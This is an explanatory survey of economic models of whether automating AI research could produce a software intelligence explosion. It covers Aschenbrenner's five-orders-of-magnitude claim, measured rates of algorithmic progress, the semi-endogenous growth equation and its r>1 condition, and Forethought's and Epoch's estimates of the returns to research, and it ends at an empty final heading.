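# Quantitative models of whether automating AI research produces a software intelligence explosion

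## What is claimed and how software progress is measured

A software intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of AI progress that happens because AI systems improve AI software, while the stock of computing hardware stays the same. It is a narrow version of an idea from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that outdid people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines. He called the result an intelligence explosion. In the last few years, a small group of economists and AI forecasters has tried to estimate how fast AI systems would improve if AI took over the research and engineering at an AI company and the company received no additional chips.

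Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, conclude that such an explosion is possible, though they call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. Their co-authors include the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Hardware and software

Developers can improve AI systems by using more computing power ("compute"), which means buying more chips or better ones, or by improving the software. In this literature, "software" covers nearly everything other than the chips, including the architecture of the network, the training algorithm, the data, the fine-tuning after the main training run, and the "scaffolding" of tools and programs around the finished model. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, describe GPT-3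 as basically a scaled-up GPT-2, so that improvement came from hardware. ChatGPT was mostly a software improvement, since OpenAI modified GPT-3.5 to hold an informative conversation and gave it a good interface.

Researchers usually measure software progress by the compute it saves, because software has no natural unit like the arithmetic operations used to count compute. Training efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to train a system to a given level of performance. If one year's methods need 100 units of compute to produce a model of some quality, and the next year's methods need 25, training efficiency has risen fourfold. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by training efficiency. A developer that keeps the same chips but becomes four times as efficient therefore has as much effective compute as if it had kept the old methods and used four times the chips. These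 quantities grow by such large factors that people count their growth in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models is growing about fivefold a year (0.7 OOMs) and algorithmic efficiency roughly two- to sixfold a year (0.3 to 0.8 OOMs). A software explosion would have to happen without the growth in compute.

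Software improvements alone could produce rapid AI progress because they take effect with short delays. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three loops through which AI could improve AI. In the software loop, the main delay is training a new frontier model, which takes about three months, and fine-tuning takes much less. When AI designs better chips, factories can begin printing a new design within weeks, but matching the existing stock of chips would take roughly a year, which the paper estimates from how fast Nvidia's AI chip revenue has doubled. When AI and robots build more chip factories, the delay is years. Software is also the most likely of the three to be fully automated first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies have direct access to their own workflows.

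Eth and Davidson hold hardware fixed, though nobody expects that in practice, to see how far software, the fastest feedback loop, could go on its own. They note that most proposals for governing AI rely on tracking or limiting chips, and that rapid software progress would quickly make those proposals outdated. The loop's short delays don't guarantee acceleration, which also requires each doubling of research effort to yield more than one doubling of software, a condition modellers write as r > 1.

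### Aschenbrenner's claim

The best-known claim about how large the effect could be is in *Situational Awareness*, an essay series published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The chapter *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* argues that AI systems that match human researchers could compress a decade of algorithmic progress, five or more orders of magnitude, into a year or less.

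He projected that by 2027 AI companies would own tens of millions of graphics processors. Assuming that a person thinks at about 100 tokens (word fragments) a minute, he estimated that this hardware could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers, and soon run them at ten or more times human speed. A leading laboratory at the time had a few hundred people doing this work, so research effort would rise about a millionfold.

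Aschenbrenner's headcount has held up reasonably well. Chan and colleagues did a similar calculation with 2026 figures. OpenAI alone can generate about ten trillion tokens a day, and AI systems working on research tasks for up to eight hours use about 500,000 tokens on average. If expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's, that gives 20 million researcher-equivalents, though the number could be about ten times higher or lower. Aschenbrenner's figure of 100 tokens a minute comes to 48,000 over an eight-hour day, which would put the headcount at the high end of their range.

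He assumed that a millionfold increase in research effort would speed up progress only tenfold, to allow for everything that could get in the way. This makes the claim more modest than its headline. If pace rises as a power of effort, these figures imply an exponent of one sixth, so each doubling of effort speeds up progress by only about 12%. In an abstract for a talk at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), he estimated that algorithmic efficiency was improving by about half an order of magnitude a year, the same as his figure for compute. At ten times that pace, it would improve by five orders of magnitude in one year.

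Aschenbrenner himself discussed four obstacles. He thought the most important was that experiments need compute, which adding a million researchers would not increase. He answered that automated researchers could surely use the same compute ten times more effectively by avoiding bugs and choosing experiments well. He also thought a long tail of hard-to-automate tasks might delay full automation, and guessed the delay would be a couple of years. Software on given hardware might be near its limits, but he doubted this because current methods are still rudimentary. Finally, ideas get harder to find, but he argued that a millionfold boost in research effort is far larger than the growth in effort that has sustained progress so far. Most of these replies are judgements of plausibility, and he did not build a model of how the obstacles combine.

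Other people's models can be compared with Aschenbrenner's threshold of five orders of magnitude (5 OOMs), a 100,000-fold gain in training efficiency within twelve months on fixed hardware. That is about 16.6 doublings, or one every 22 days. The threshold excludes what he called "unhobbling", changes such as turning a chatbot into an agent, which he expected to add large gains on top of the efficiency trend.

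There are two ways to reach the threshold. Automation could immediately make research about ten times faster and keep it at that speed for a year, which would require no feedback. Or the first jump could be smaller, and the feedback loop could then speed up research further each month. Aschenbrenner relied on the size of the first jump, although he also read the evidence as favouring acceleration.

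### How fast software improves now

Any claim of the form "ten times faster" needs a figure for the present pace, and the published figures differ a good deal.

The usual starting point is a 2024 study by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. According to the summary in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), the study covers 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and finds that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). The data predate "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They also describe base models, without the later fine-tuning and scaffolding.

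To correct for the missing parts, Eth and Davidson compared the 8-month estimate with an informal analysis in which the cost of running a language model of given quality halved about every 3.6 months. The 8-month figure was probably too slow, because individual post-training techniques often bring gains in particular domains equivalent to more than five times the training compute. The running-cost figure was probably too fast, because it includes cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They chose a figure roughly midway between the two, about six months. Their survey of other fields shows that such rates vary too widely to be treated as constant. Training efficiency doubled every 16 months in image recognition and every 25 days for the video game Dota, and nearly half of the algorithm families in a survey that went beyond AI had hardly improved over several decades.

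A faster estimate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a collaboration between Epoch and Google DeepMind. Single benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so the team first combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one capability scale. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as

C = k ln F + b

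where k is the payoff to extra compute and b the quality of the algorithms. To find k they needed models that differ in compute but share a recipe, and they had three such families, all of them versions of Meta's LLaMA, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. With k in hand they could work out b for every other model, and among models at the frontier b had risen by 0.297 a year. The yearly saving in compute is e raised to the power 0.297/0.168, or about sixfold. Chan and colleagues cite this work for a doubling time of roughly 4.5 months.

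Twelve models are little data for estimating a number in the denominator of an exponent. The yearly gain is fourfold when estimated from the LLaMA 2 family alone and twentyfold from LLaMA 3.1, and Ho and colleagues give the full range as 1 to 50 times. Following the models with the best algorithms for their date, instead of the most capable ones, raises the central estimate to about ninefold. Estimating k from all models at once lowers the central estimate to between 2.7 and 3.5 times, though the team expects this to be biased downward because gains from better algorithms get attributed to more compute.

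Estimates are higher for catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an earlier system's capability falls. The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, published such an estimate in December 2025. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain AI, reports that published estimates range from 3 to 60 times a year. As a check, Ho and colleagues looked for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute. They got estimates from 2 to 400 times, with a median near 10, but considered the method unreliable. Catch-up rates are relevant to who else can soon build a dangerous system, but they are a doubtful baseline for frontier research because followers can train on the leader's outputs, while the leader has nobody to copy.

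Tadepalli, in one of the newest estimates, finds slow progress. He pooled three estimates of training efficiency with one estimate of the compute needed to run a model at a fixed score on a science benchmark, and got growth of 0.92 log points a year. That is about 2.5-fold a year, or a doubling every nine months, with a range from 1.5- to 7.5-fold. He notes that sources disagree by an order of magnitude, and that this disagreement contributes more than any other input to his uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs.

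Most of the central estimates of the doubling time fall between four and nine months. Choosing among them is partly a matter of taste, since the older Epoch figure rests on more models and a simpler method, while the 4.5-month figure rests on more recent systems and a fragile value of k. All of the estimates also come from years when compute was growing fast, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) traces most of the measured gains to innovations that help only as compute grows.

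### What the baseline does to the threshold

Dividing 16.6 doublings by the number that now occur in a year gives the steady speed-up that five OOMs in twelve months would require.

| Baseline | Gain per year | Doubling time | Steady speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, pooled estimate | 2.5× | 9 months | 12.5× |
| Epoch, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8× | 8 months | 11× |
| Aschenbrenner's half an OOM | 3.2× | 7.2 months | 10× |
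| Eth and Davidson | 4× | 6 months | 8.3× |
| Chan and colleagues | 6.3× | 4.5 months | 6.2× |
| Top of the range in *The Closing Window* | 60× | 2 months | 2.8× |

A modeller who starts from eight months needs nearly twice the speed-up from automation as one who starts from 4.5 months. Two forecasts with the same assumptions about automated research can therefore differ on whether the threshold is reached. In a model with feedback, the speed-up changes over the year, so the last column gives the average required.

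With a faster baseline, the threshold also represents fewer years of progress. At half an OOM a year, five OOMs are a decade of software progress, as Aschenbrenner said. At a doubling every 4.5 months, they are a little over six years of progress, and a decade would be eight OOMs. The capability scale of Ho and colleagues allows a rough conversion from effective compute to capability. With their average k, a 100,000-fold gain in effective compute adds about 1.9 units, compared with about 1.05 units between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Frontier models have been gaining 0.55 units a year from hardware and software together, so crossing the threshold would fit about three and a half years of recent overall progress into one. This assumes that capability keeps rising linearly with the logarithm of compute, far beyond the range of the data.

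Training efficiency is only a proxy for the amount of useful research that AI can do, which is what drives the loop. If models run more efficiently, the same chips can support more automated researchers. Better training efficiency instead yields a more capable model, and Chan and colleagues concede that nobody knows how many extra researchers that is equivalent to. They call the lack of an agreed measure of software quality frustrating, and existing models rely on assumptions in its place.

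### The main models

Three models from 2025 have shaped the discussion. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, an Oxford research institute, built a simulation to estimate how large and fast a software explosion would be once AI fully automates AI research. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports that its most likely result was three years of AI progress in one year, with as many as ten possible. The AI Futures Project made the takeoff forecast behind its scenario *AI 2027* to estimate how long AI would take to go from outperforming the best human programmers to superintelligence. Epoch designed GATE, an integrated assessment model of the kind economists also use for climate policy, to trace how AI automation and the wider economy affect each other.

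Forethought's simulation and the *AI 2027* forecast both derive from a growth equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In that equation, the pace of progress depends on how much research effort goes in and how much harder each new idea is to find than the last.

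## The feedback equation and when progress accelerates

Jones's equation comes from semi-endogenous growth theory, a branch of economics in which technology comes from research and lasting growth requires a growing supply of researchers. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that with a fixed number of researchers, the equation gives slower than exponential growth because new ideas keep getting harder to find. Jones explained the exponential growth of technology by saying that better technology had let the population grow exponentially, which supplied more researchers. In the AI version, better software supplies the researchers directly.

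### The law of motion

Let S be the level of software and R the research effort that goes into improving it at a given moment. The equation is

dS/dt = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)

The left-hand side is how much software improves per unit of time, and a is a constant that sets the overall pace. Progress accelerates, in the sense that matters here, when the growth rate rises. Dividing both sides by S gives that rate:

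g = a × R^λ × S^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much the pace of progress increases when more research effort is applied at the same time. If λ were 1, doubling the effort would double the pace. Economists usually assume λ is below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate, an effect they call "stepping on toes". With λ at 0.6, doubling the effort speeds up progress by about 52%.

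The exponent β measures how much harder improvements get to find as software gets better, an effect economists call "fishing out". If effort stays the same, each doubling of software divides the growth rate by 2^β. The growth rate halves if β is 1 and falls by 16% if β is 0.25. Tadepalli gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers can't make again: removing duplicated text from web-scraped training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

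### What full automation changes

Until now, research effort has grown mainly because companies hired more people and bought more chips. Once AI does all the research, better software also increases the effort. When models become cheaper to run, the number of automated researchers rises in proportion. For gains in training efficiency, which make the researchers more capable instead, Chan and colleagues assume an equally proportional rise in their effective number, though they call the assumption questionable. R is then a constant times S, and putting this into the growth rate gives

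g = constant × S^(λ−β)

Each doubling of software now multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because there are more researchers, and divides it by 2^β, because further progress is harder. The growth rate therefore rises only if λ is larger than β, which is the same as r > 1, where r = λ/β.

Research also needs compute for experiments. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) includes it by defining research effort as L^α × C^(1−α), leaving out constants, where L is cognitive labour, C is compute for experiments, and α (alpha) is the weight of labour. With C fixed and L proportional to S, doubling software multiplies research effort by only 2^α. The growth rate becomes

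g = constant × S^(λα−β)

and r becomes λα/β. This form assumes that extra labour can always make up for missing compute to some degree, which is disputed.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reach the same condition by adding up feedback loops. They calculate the percentage by which the rate of improvement, dS/dt, rises when software improves by 1%. Past discoveries contribute 1−β, and the extra AI labour contributes λα. If the total is above 1, the growth rate rises. If it is exactly 1, software keeps growing exponentially. If it is below 1, software still improves, but its growth rate falls. They note that I. J. Good skipped this step when he wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, because it won't if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough.

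The assumption that effort grows in proportion to software is probably the weakest part of the derivation. Tadepalli objects that adding up researchers implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If large numbers can't replace quality, making models cheaper to run is worth less than the equation assumes, and making them more capable is worth more. Chan and colleagues list this as a reason why the true r could be higher than existing estimates, but it would be a reason to expect a lower r if the feedback loop mostly made AI researchers cheaper.

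### One set of symbols

The main papers write this condition differently. With Forethought's symbols as the standard, the other two translate as follows.

| Quantity | Forethought | Chan and colleagues | Whitfill and Wu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of software | S | A | A |
| Parallel-labour exponent | λ | λ | λ |
| Difficulty exponent | β | β | 1 − φ |
| Labour share | α | 1 (no compute term) | 1 − γ |
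| Progress accelerates if | λα/β > 1 | λ/β > 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |

The last column comes from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) and applies when labour and compute combine as they do in Forethought's model. Replacing φ with 1−β and 1−γ with α turns the paper's condition into 1 − β + λα > 1, which simplifies to λα > β.

Ord uses r for the whole exponent on software in the equation for dS/dt, which is 1 + λ − β when compute plays no part. His r and the ratio are easy to confuse because both have a threshold of 1, but their values can differ. Forethought's median assumptions give a ratio of 1.2 but an exponent of only 1.05.

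The ratio is popular because researchers can estimate it from history without knowing λ or β separately. If research effort and software have both been growing at steady exponential rates, the growth in effort must have exactly offset the growing difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of software. Dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of effort therefore gives λ/β, as *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) explains.

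### The doubling-time rule

The time software takes to double is inversely proportional to its growth rate. Since a doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λα−β), it changes the doubling time by the inverse factor:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(β−λα)

This rule is enough to simulate the loop one doubling at a time. Chan and colleagues work through an example without a compute term, with λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01. These values are averages of Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's central estimates for three subfields of AI research, and they give r = 1.39. Each doubling takes 2^(−0.39), or about 76%, as long as the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, as it does at present, and the next three take about 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months. After 8.5 doublings, software is improving ten times as fast as at the start. For simplicity, Chan and colleagues round this up to nine doublings,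 which take about 17 months in total. By then, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

Most of this large acceleration comes late. In the first twelve months, software doubles about 3.7 times, a 13-fold gain (1.1 OOMs), compared with 0.8 OOMs if it kept doubling every 4.5 months. Software gains the most in the last twelve months before the pace reaches tenfold, from about month 5 to month 17, but even that gain is 2.2 OOMs, well short of five.

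The example also sets λ to 1.40, which is surprising because Whitfill and Wu, Ord, and Tadepalli all assume it is at most 1. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, the opposite of the stepping-on-toes effect. If we lower λ to 1, and lower β with it to keep r at 1.39, the tenfold pace arrives after about 23 months instead of 17. If λα is 0.3, Forethought's median, it takes about six years.

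### Infinite software in finite time

If each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. In the example from Chan and colleagues, the doubling times add up to about 19 months, at which point the equation gives an infinite level of software. The equation reaches infinity in a finite time whenever r is above 1. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. Ord describes an early version from 1985 by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. If computers double in speed in two years and then take over the research that makes them faster, the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. The whole series, including the first two-year doubling, takes four years.

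Ord is not sure that anyone working in the field believes this will happen. Chan and colleagues say the equations break down in the limit, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited. Forethought's model puts a ceiling on software and lets r fall as software approaches it. Cunningham and colleagues don't assume constant exponents, so in their framework progress can accelerate for a while and then stop accelerating.

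The infinity also depends on the choice of a power law. Ord shows that if dS/dt grows with S × log S, instead of with a power of S above 1, the growth rate keeps rising but software doesn't reach infinity in finite time. This could happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of others grew. He concedes that the range between exponential growth and reaching infinity in finite time is narrow in such models, and that either stepping on toes or fishing out could easily push progress out of it.

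Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch, raises a more practical objection to the constant λ, arguing that no fixed exponent can hold for an unlimited number of researchers. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell 2026) gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do that in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds. A project can therefore use only a limited amount of research effort at any given time, and better tools for dividing and coordinating work raise that limit.

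The loop's outcome depends on how fast that limit rises. If it rises at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the usual condition, r > 1, still determines whether there is an explosion. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself, the explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely. Trammell says that researchers have barely studied which of these cases is realistic, but he expects a large one-time gain when AI replaces people, since copies of a model can share code and experiment logs without years of training.

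The equation can still be useful, because a hyperbola, like an exponential, can describe a process well for a while before it fails. Ord notes that even a short period of good fit could cover a very large range of capabilities. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the same condition and concludes that hyperbolic growth in software is plausible enough to prepare for.

Whether the example from Chan and colleagues reaches the 5-OOM threshold depends heavily on how long the equation stays accurate. Taken literally, the equation allows a twelve-month window to contain arbitrarily large amounts of progress if it ends close enough to the point where progress becomes infinite. The year that ends about four days before that point contains five OOMs. By then software would be improving about 140 times as fast as at the start and doubling roughly once a day. If the equation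 fails soon after the pace reaches ten times its starting level, the example falls short of the threshold.

### Why r does not set the speed

The doubling-time rule depends on the difference λα − β, while r is the ratio λα/β. Each time software doubles, the pace of progress doubles λα × (1 − 1/r) times, which equals β × (r − 1). Acceleration can therefore be fast or slow for the same r, depending on the size of the exponents.

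| | λα | β | r | Doublings of pace per doubling of software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, example | 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 0.39 |
| Forethought, median | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 0.05 |

The two values of r are close, and later estimates could easily reverse their order. But software has to double about 2.6 times for the pace to double in the example from Chan and colleagues, compared with 20 times at Forethought's median. Some of this gap comes from the units, because Forethought counts software as having doubled when a gain is worth as much as doubling the number of AI researchers. It assumes that this has recently happened every three months, while training efficiency has doubled every six. At those rates, Forethought's 20 doublings correspond to 10 doublings of training efficiency, which is still about four times as many as in the other example.

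Historical data are less help here than in estimating r. The ratio of the two growth rates gives r regardless of the size of λ and β, and Tadepalli adds that the data can't determine the exponents separately without some choice of scale, because the level of technology has no natural unit. A modeller can have good evidence that progress would accelerate and still not know whether its pace would take months or decades to rise tenfold.

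An r above 1 is therefore not enough to produce five OOMs in a year. With Forethought's median exponents, no initial jump and no ceiling, software would double about 4.2 times in the first twelve months, compared with four times without acceleration. Those 4.2 doublings correspond to a little over a fourfold gain in training efficiency, or 0.6 OOMs.

The threshold also doesn't require an r above 1. If r is exactly 1 and the baseline doubling time is 4.5 months, a steady 6.2-fold speed-up would be enough. A larger speed-up could meet the threshold even if the growth rate falls. For example, if automation speeds up research tenfold, λα is 0.3 and β is 0.35, then r is 0.86 and each doubling takes 3.5% longer than the last, but the 16.6 doublings still take only about ten months.

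An initial jump in the pace of progress and an r above 1 reinforce each other, because the jump shortens every later doubling by the same factor. Chan and colleagues start their example at today's pace. If the equation held throughout, five orders of magnitude of progress would take almost 19 months. A jump to only 1.6 times today's pace would cut that to twelve months, though software would again have to be doubling about once a day by the end.

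## Estimates of the returns to research effort

AI has not yet done all of its own research, so estimates of r come from fields where people did the work. If doubling human research effort in a field more than doubled the efficiency of its software (r > 1), AI researchers whose numbers grow in proportion to software efficiency should be able to accelerate progress. Most central estimates for AI are a little above 1, but most of their uncertainty ranges extend below 1. The data also come from years when compute was growing quickly, which it would not be in a software explosion.

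### Dividing one growth rate by another

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of a field's software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort in that field. The best-known use of this method, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020), compared technological progress with research effort across the whole economy, including computer hardware, agriculture and drug development. It found that keeping progress at a constant rate took more and more researchers.

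For the United States as a whole, Bloom and colleagues measured progress by total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. They estimated research effort by dividing spending on intellectual property by the wages of highly educated workers. According to *Estimating Idea Production*, productivity grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014 and research effort by 5.15%. Dividing 1.41 by 5.15 gives an r of about 0.27, so each doubling of research effort raised productivity by about 21%. Bloom and colleagues used a slightly different calculation and got 0.32.

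*Estimating Idea Production*, by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch, fitted a statistical model to the same data and estimated r at 0.25, with a standard error of 0.056, assuming that research effort has a positive effect. The paper could not confirm that assumption, because a test of whether measured research effort had any influence on productivity gave a p-value of 0.13, above the usual threshold of 0.05. An estimate of r can therefore look precise merely because the method assumes that research effort caused the progress.

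The two series also rise almost in parallel, with a correlation of 0.974, so 67 years of data are about as informative for separating λ from β as three independent observations. Most fields of AI have much shorter records, and often the only output figure is an average growth rate.

### Estimates for software

Epoch's researchers applied the same equation to several kinds of software. Eth and Davidson report these central estimates:

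| Field | r |
|---|---|
| Solvers that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold | 3.5 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), data efficiency | 1.6 |
| Computer vision, training efficiency | 1.4 |
| Linear programming (optimisation under linear constraints) | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |

Eth and Davidson consider computer vision the most relevant of these to frontier AI. Training efficiency in that field doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022, which would give an r of 1.4 if the research population doubled about every 12.6 months. The 5th to 95th percentile range for r is 0.8 to 2.4. Chess has much better output data, because people can measure the strength of every version of a chess program. It is the only field in the table with a central estimate below 1.

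They also roughly estimated an r of 4 for algorithms in general, based on the median family of algorithms improving by 28% a year on large problems while programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7% a year. They advise particular caution about this figure. For comparison, Davidson had earlier estimated an r of about 7 for computing hardware and 5 for graphics processors, though both may be too high.

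From this evidence, Eth and Davidson guessed that r for AI software is between 1 and 4, once gains in capability and post-training are included. They lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where hardware stops growing. The geometric midpoint of that range is 1, the threshold for acceleration, so their evidence makes acceleration plausible but not much more likely than not.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill added an estimate for language models. They measured research effort by the number of papers published in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language modelling, and combined it with existing estimates of software progress in each field. Chan and colleagues report that the central values of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Language models have the highest central value and the only 90% interval entirely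 above 1 (1.07 to 3.21). The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71.

Ho and Whitfill then tried a second approach that does not rely on papers. They used OpenAI's growth since late 2022 and treated research effort as a mixture of staff and compute:

λ/β = g_A / (ε × g_K + (1 − ε) × g_L)

Here g_A, g_K and g_L are the annual growth rates of software efficiency, compute and staff, in natural-log units, and ε is the weight of compute in research. Software efficiency grew about threefold a year (g_A = 1.1), compute about 3.7-fold (g_K = 1.3) and staff about 2.3-fold (g_L = 0.85). ε is set at 0.67 because compute accounts for roughly that share of research spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget suggests a share of 59%, and a calculation that counts only research staff, but includes their equity and a broader set of research costs, suggests 75%.

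With these inputs, research effort grew by about 1.15 log points a year, and λ/β is 0.96. The ratio is proportional to the rate of software improvement in log points. It would be about 1.6 if training efficiency rose sixfold a year, as the Rosetta Stone study estimated, and 0.8 with Tadepalli's figure of 0.92 log points a year.

These ratios assume that staff and compute grow together. When compute is fixed and extra labour can partly replace it, r is the ratio multiplied by labour's share, which here is one third. Ho and Whitfill note that this correction lowers all their central estimates below 1, including the one for language models, which falls from 1.9 to about 0.6. The 17-month example from Chan and colleagues has no compute term and uses the uncorrected values.

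### Forethought's adjustments

Forethought uses a median r of 1.2 in its simulation. It starts from the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and makes five adjustments.

| Reason for the adjustment | Change | r afterwards | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better training makes models more capable | × 2 | 2.8 | Small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity |
| Post-training adds further gains | × 1.45 | 4 | Judgement |
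| Compute for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 | Judgement |
| The scale of hardware stays fixed | × 9/16 | 1.7 | Two measurements of progress in image recognition |
| Returns get worse before full automation | − 0.5 | 1.2 | Calculation from an assumed distance to the limits of software |

Forethought doubles the estimate to account for capability because it measures software by its worth in additional AI researchers. It asks how many times the number of copies of the old model would have to double to match the usefulness of one doubling of training efficiency. Small experiments suggest about 1.7 times, and studies of how productivity varies between people suggest about 2.5. Forethought gives more weight to the experiments but settles on 2, close to the midpoint.

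No calculation supports the factor of 1.45 for post-training. Fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding can make a model more capable and let it work faster, which could matter a great deal. But these methods might run out of easy gains if the underlying model stays the same.

The factor of 0.75 for experiment compute is also a judgement. Growing compute has let researchers run more experiments of any given size each year, which explains some past progress. Forethought makes only a modest reduction because it thinks the most important experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs have grown with the supply of compute, so researchers can't run more experiments of that kind than before. Forethought adds that experiments are less of a bottleneck in post-training.

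This one-quarter reduction in r looks too small for Forethought's own model, which gives labour and compute equal weight in research. If the two had grown equally fast, half of the growth in research effort would have come from compute, and holding compute fixed should halve r. The smaller reduction fits the model only if useful experiment compute grew a third as fast as the number of researchers. That is possible if only the largest experiments count, but the OpenAI figures show total compute growing faster than staff. Multiplying r by 0.5 instead of 0.75, with the other steps unchanged, would give a final r of about 0.8.

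The hardware-scale adjustment has a firmer numerical basis. Each time compute grew, researchers may have found easy improvements that worked only at the new scale, and they would stop finding these if hardware stayed fixed. OpenAI measured the compute needed to reach one fixed level of performance on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months. Epoch's estimate of the doubling time was nine months. Forethought attributes the whole gap to this effect, but the two estimates also used different methods and covered different years, and neither is about language models.

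For the last step, Forethought assumes that software is ten orders of magnitude from its effective limits and that r falls by an equal amount with each order of magnitude of progress, reaching zero at the limits. The distance to the limits is largely guesswork. Forethought expects software to advance three orders of magnitude by 2030, which would lower r by 0.5. At its assumed rate of half an order of magnitude a year, r would be about 0.09 higher for each year sooner that full automation arrived.

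The final estimate of r, 1.2, is close to the initial 1.4 only because large adjustments offset each other. The first two multiply r by 2.9, and the other three together reduce it by a slightly larger factor. Without the post-training adjustment, the result would be about 0.83.

Forethought allows r to be up to three times higher or lower than its median of 1.2, giving a range from 0.4 to 3.6. It uses a log-uniform distribution, in which equal ratios are equally likely, so the probability that r is above 1 is about 58%. With a median of 0.8 and the same spread, the probability would be about 40%. The data do not show which median is better.

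### Training efficiency and running costs

Converting capability into numbers of researchers is speculative, so as a check, Forethought also estimates r without this step, counting only reductions in the compute needed to run a model.

Forethought again starts with an r of 1.4, but that figure is for training efficiency, which can improve faster than running efficiency. DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" scaling study recommends dividing extra training compute about equally between a larger model and more data. When training becomes four times as efficient, the model that reaches a given performance may therefore be only half as large and need half as much compute to run. This could reduce r by up to half, and Forethought lowers it to about 1.

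Forethought then raises the estimate of r to between 1 and 2, because developers have other ways to make models more efficient to run. They can train a small model to imitate a large one, remove parameters, store the parameters at lower numerical precision, or save intermediate results for reuse. Forethought concludes that r is fairly likely to be above 1 even without gains in capability.

The check would be more convincing if it included the downward adjustments from the main estimate, because fixed hardware would also affect research on running costs. Multiplying the range of 1 to 2 by those adjustments, 0.75 and 9/16, gives roughly 0.4 to 0.85, before any allowance for worsening returns. These factors may be too severe if research on running costs needs less compute, but Forethought does not argue this for this estimate.

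Capability gains could still push r above 1, and Ho and Whitfill accept that the returns to intelligence might be extremely high. But they add that intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute, so using it as the measure of output would lower r.

### Counting the researchers

The accuracy of an estimate of r depends on how well it measures research effort. Counts of papers or researchers in one field leave out ideas from other fields. For example, the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, uses "residual connections", shortcuts that carry information past some of a network's layers. Ho and Whitfill explain that this idea came in large part from computer vision, so a count of language papers misses some of the work behind language models. Adding all computer vision papers would overstate the effort, since many have nothing to do with language.

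Leaving a field out distorts the estimate of r only if research there grew at a different rate. *Estimating Idea Production* notes that in a new field, narrow counts of research effort often grow much faster than broad ones, because they start from almost nothing. This makes r look too low. Ho and Whitfill think their OpenAI estimate may have this bias, since staff and compute have probably grown more slowly in universities than in AI companies. They add that the bias could be small, because nobody knows whether ideas from outside the leading companies will work at the scale of frontier models, which may make those ideas less useful.

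If the average researcher became less able as the field grew, headcount would overstate the growth of effort, and the true r would be higher than estimated. But staff numbers also leave out the work that AI systems now do, so estimates based on them that include recent years understate the growth of effort and overstate r. Chan and colleagues argue that better estimates require companies to disclose how they divide research spending among people, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI researchers.

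### Progress that depended on growing compute

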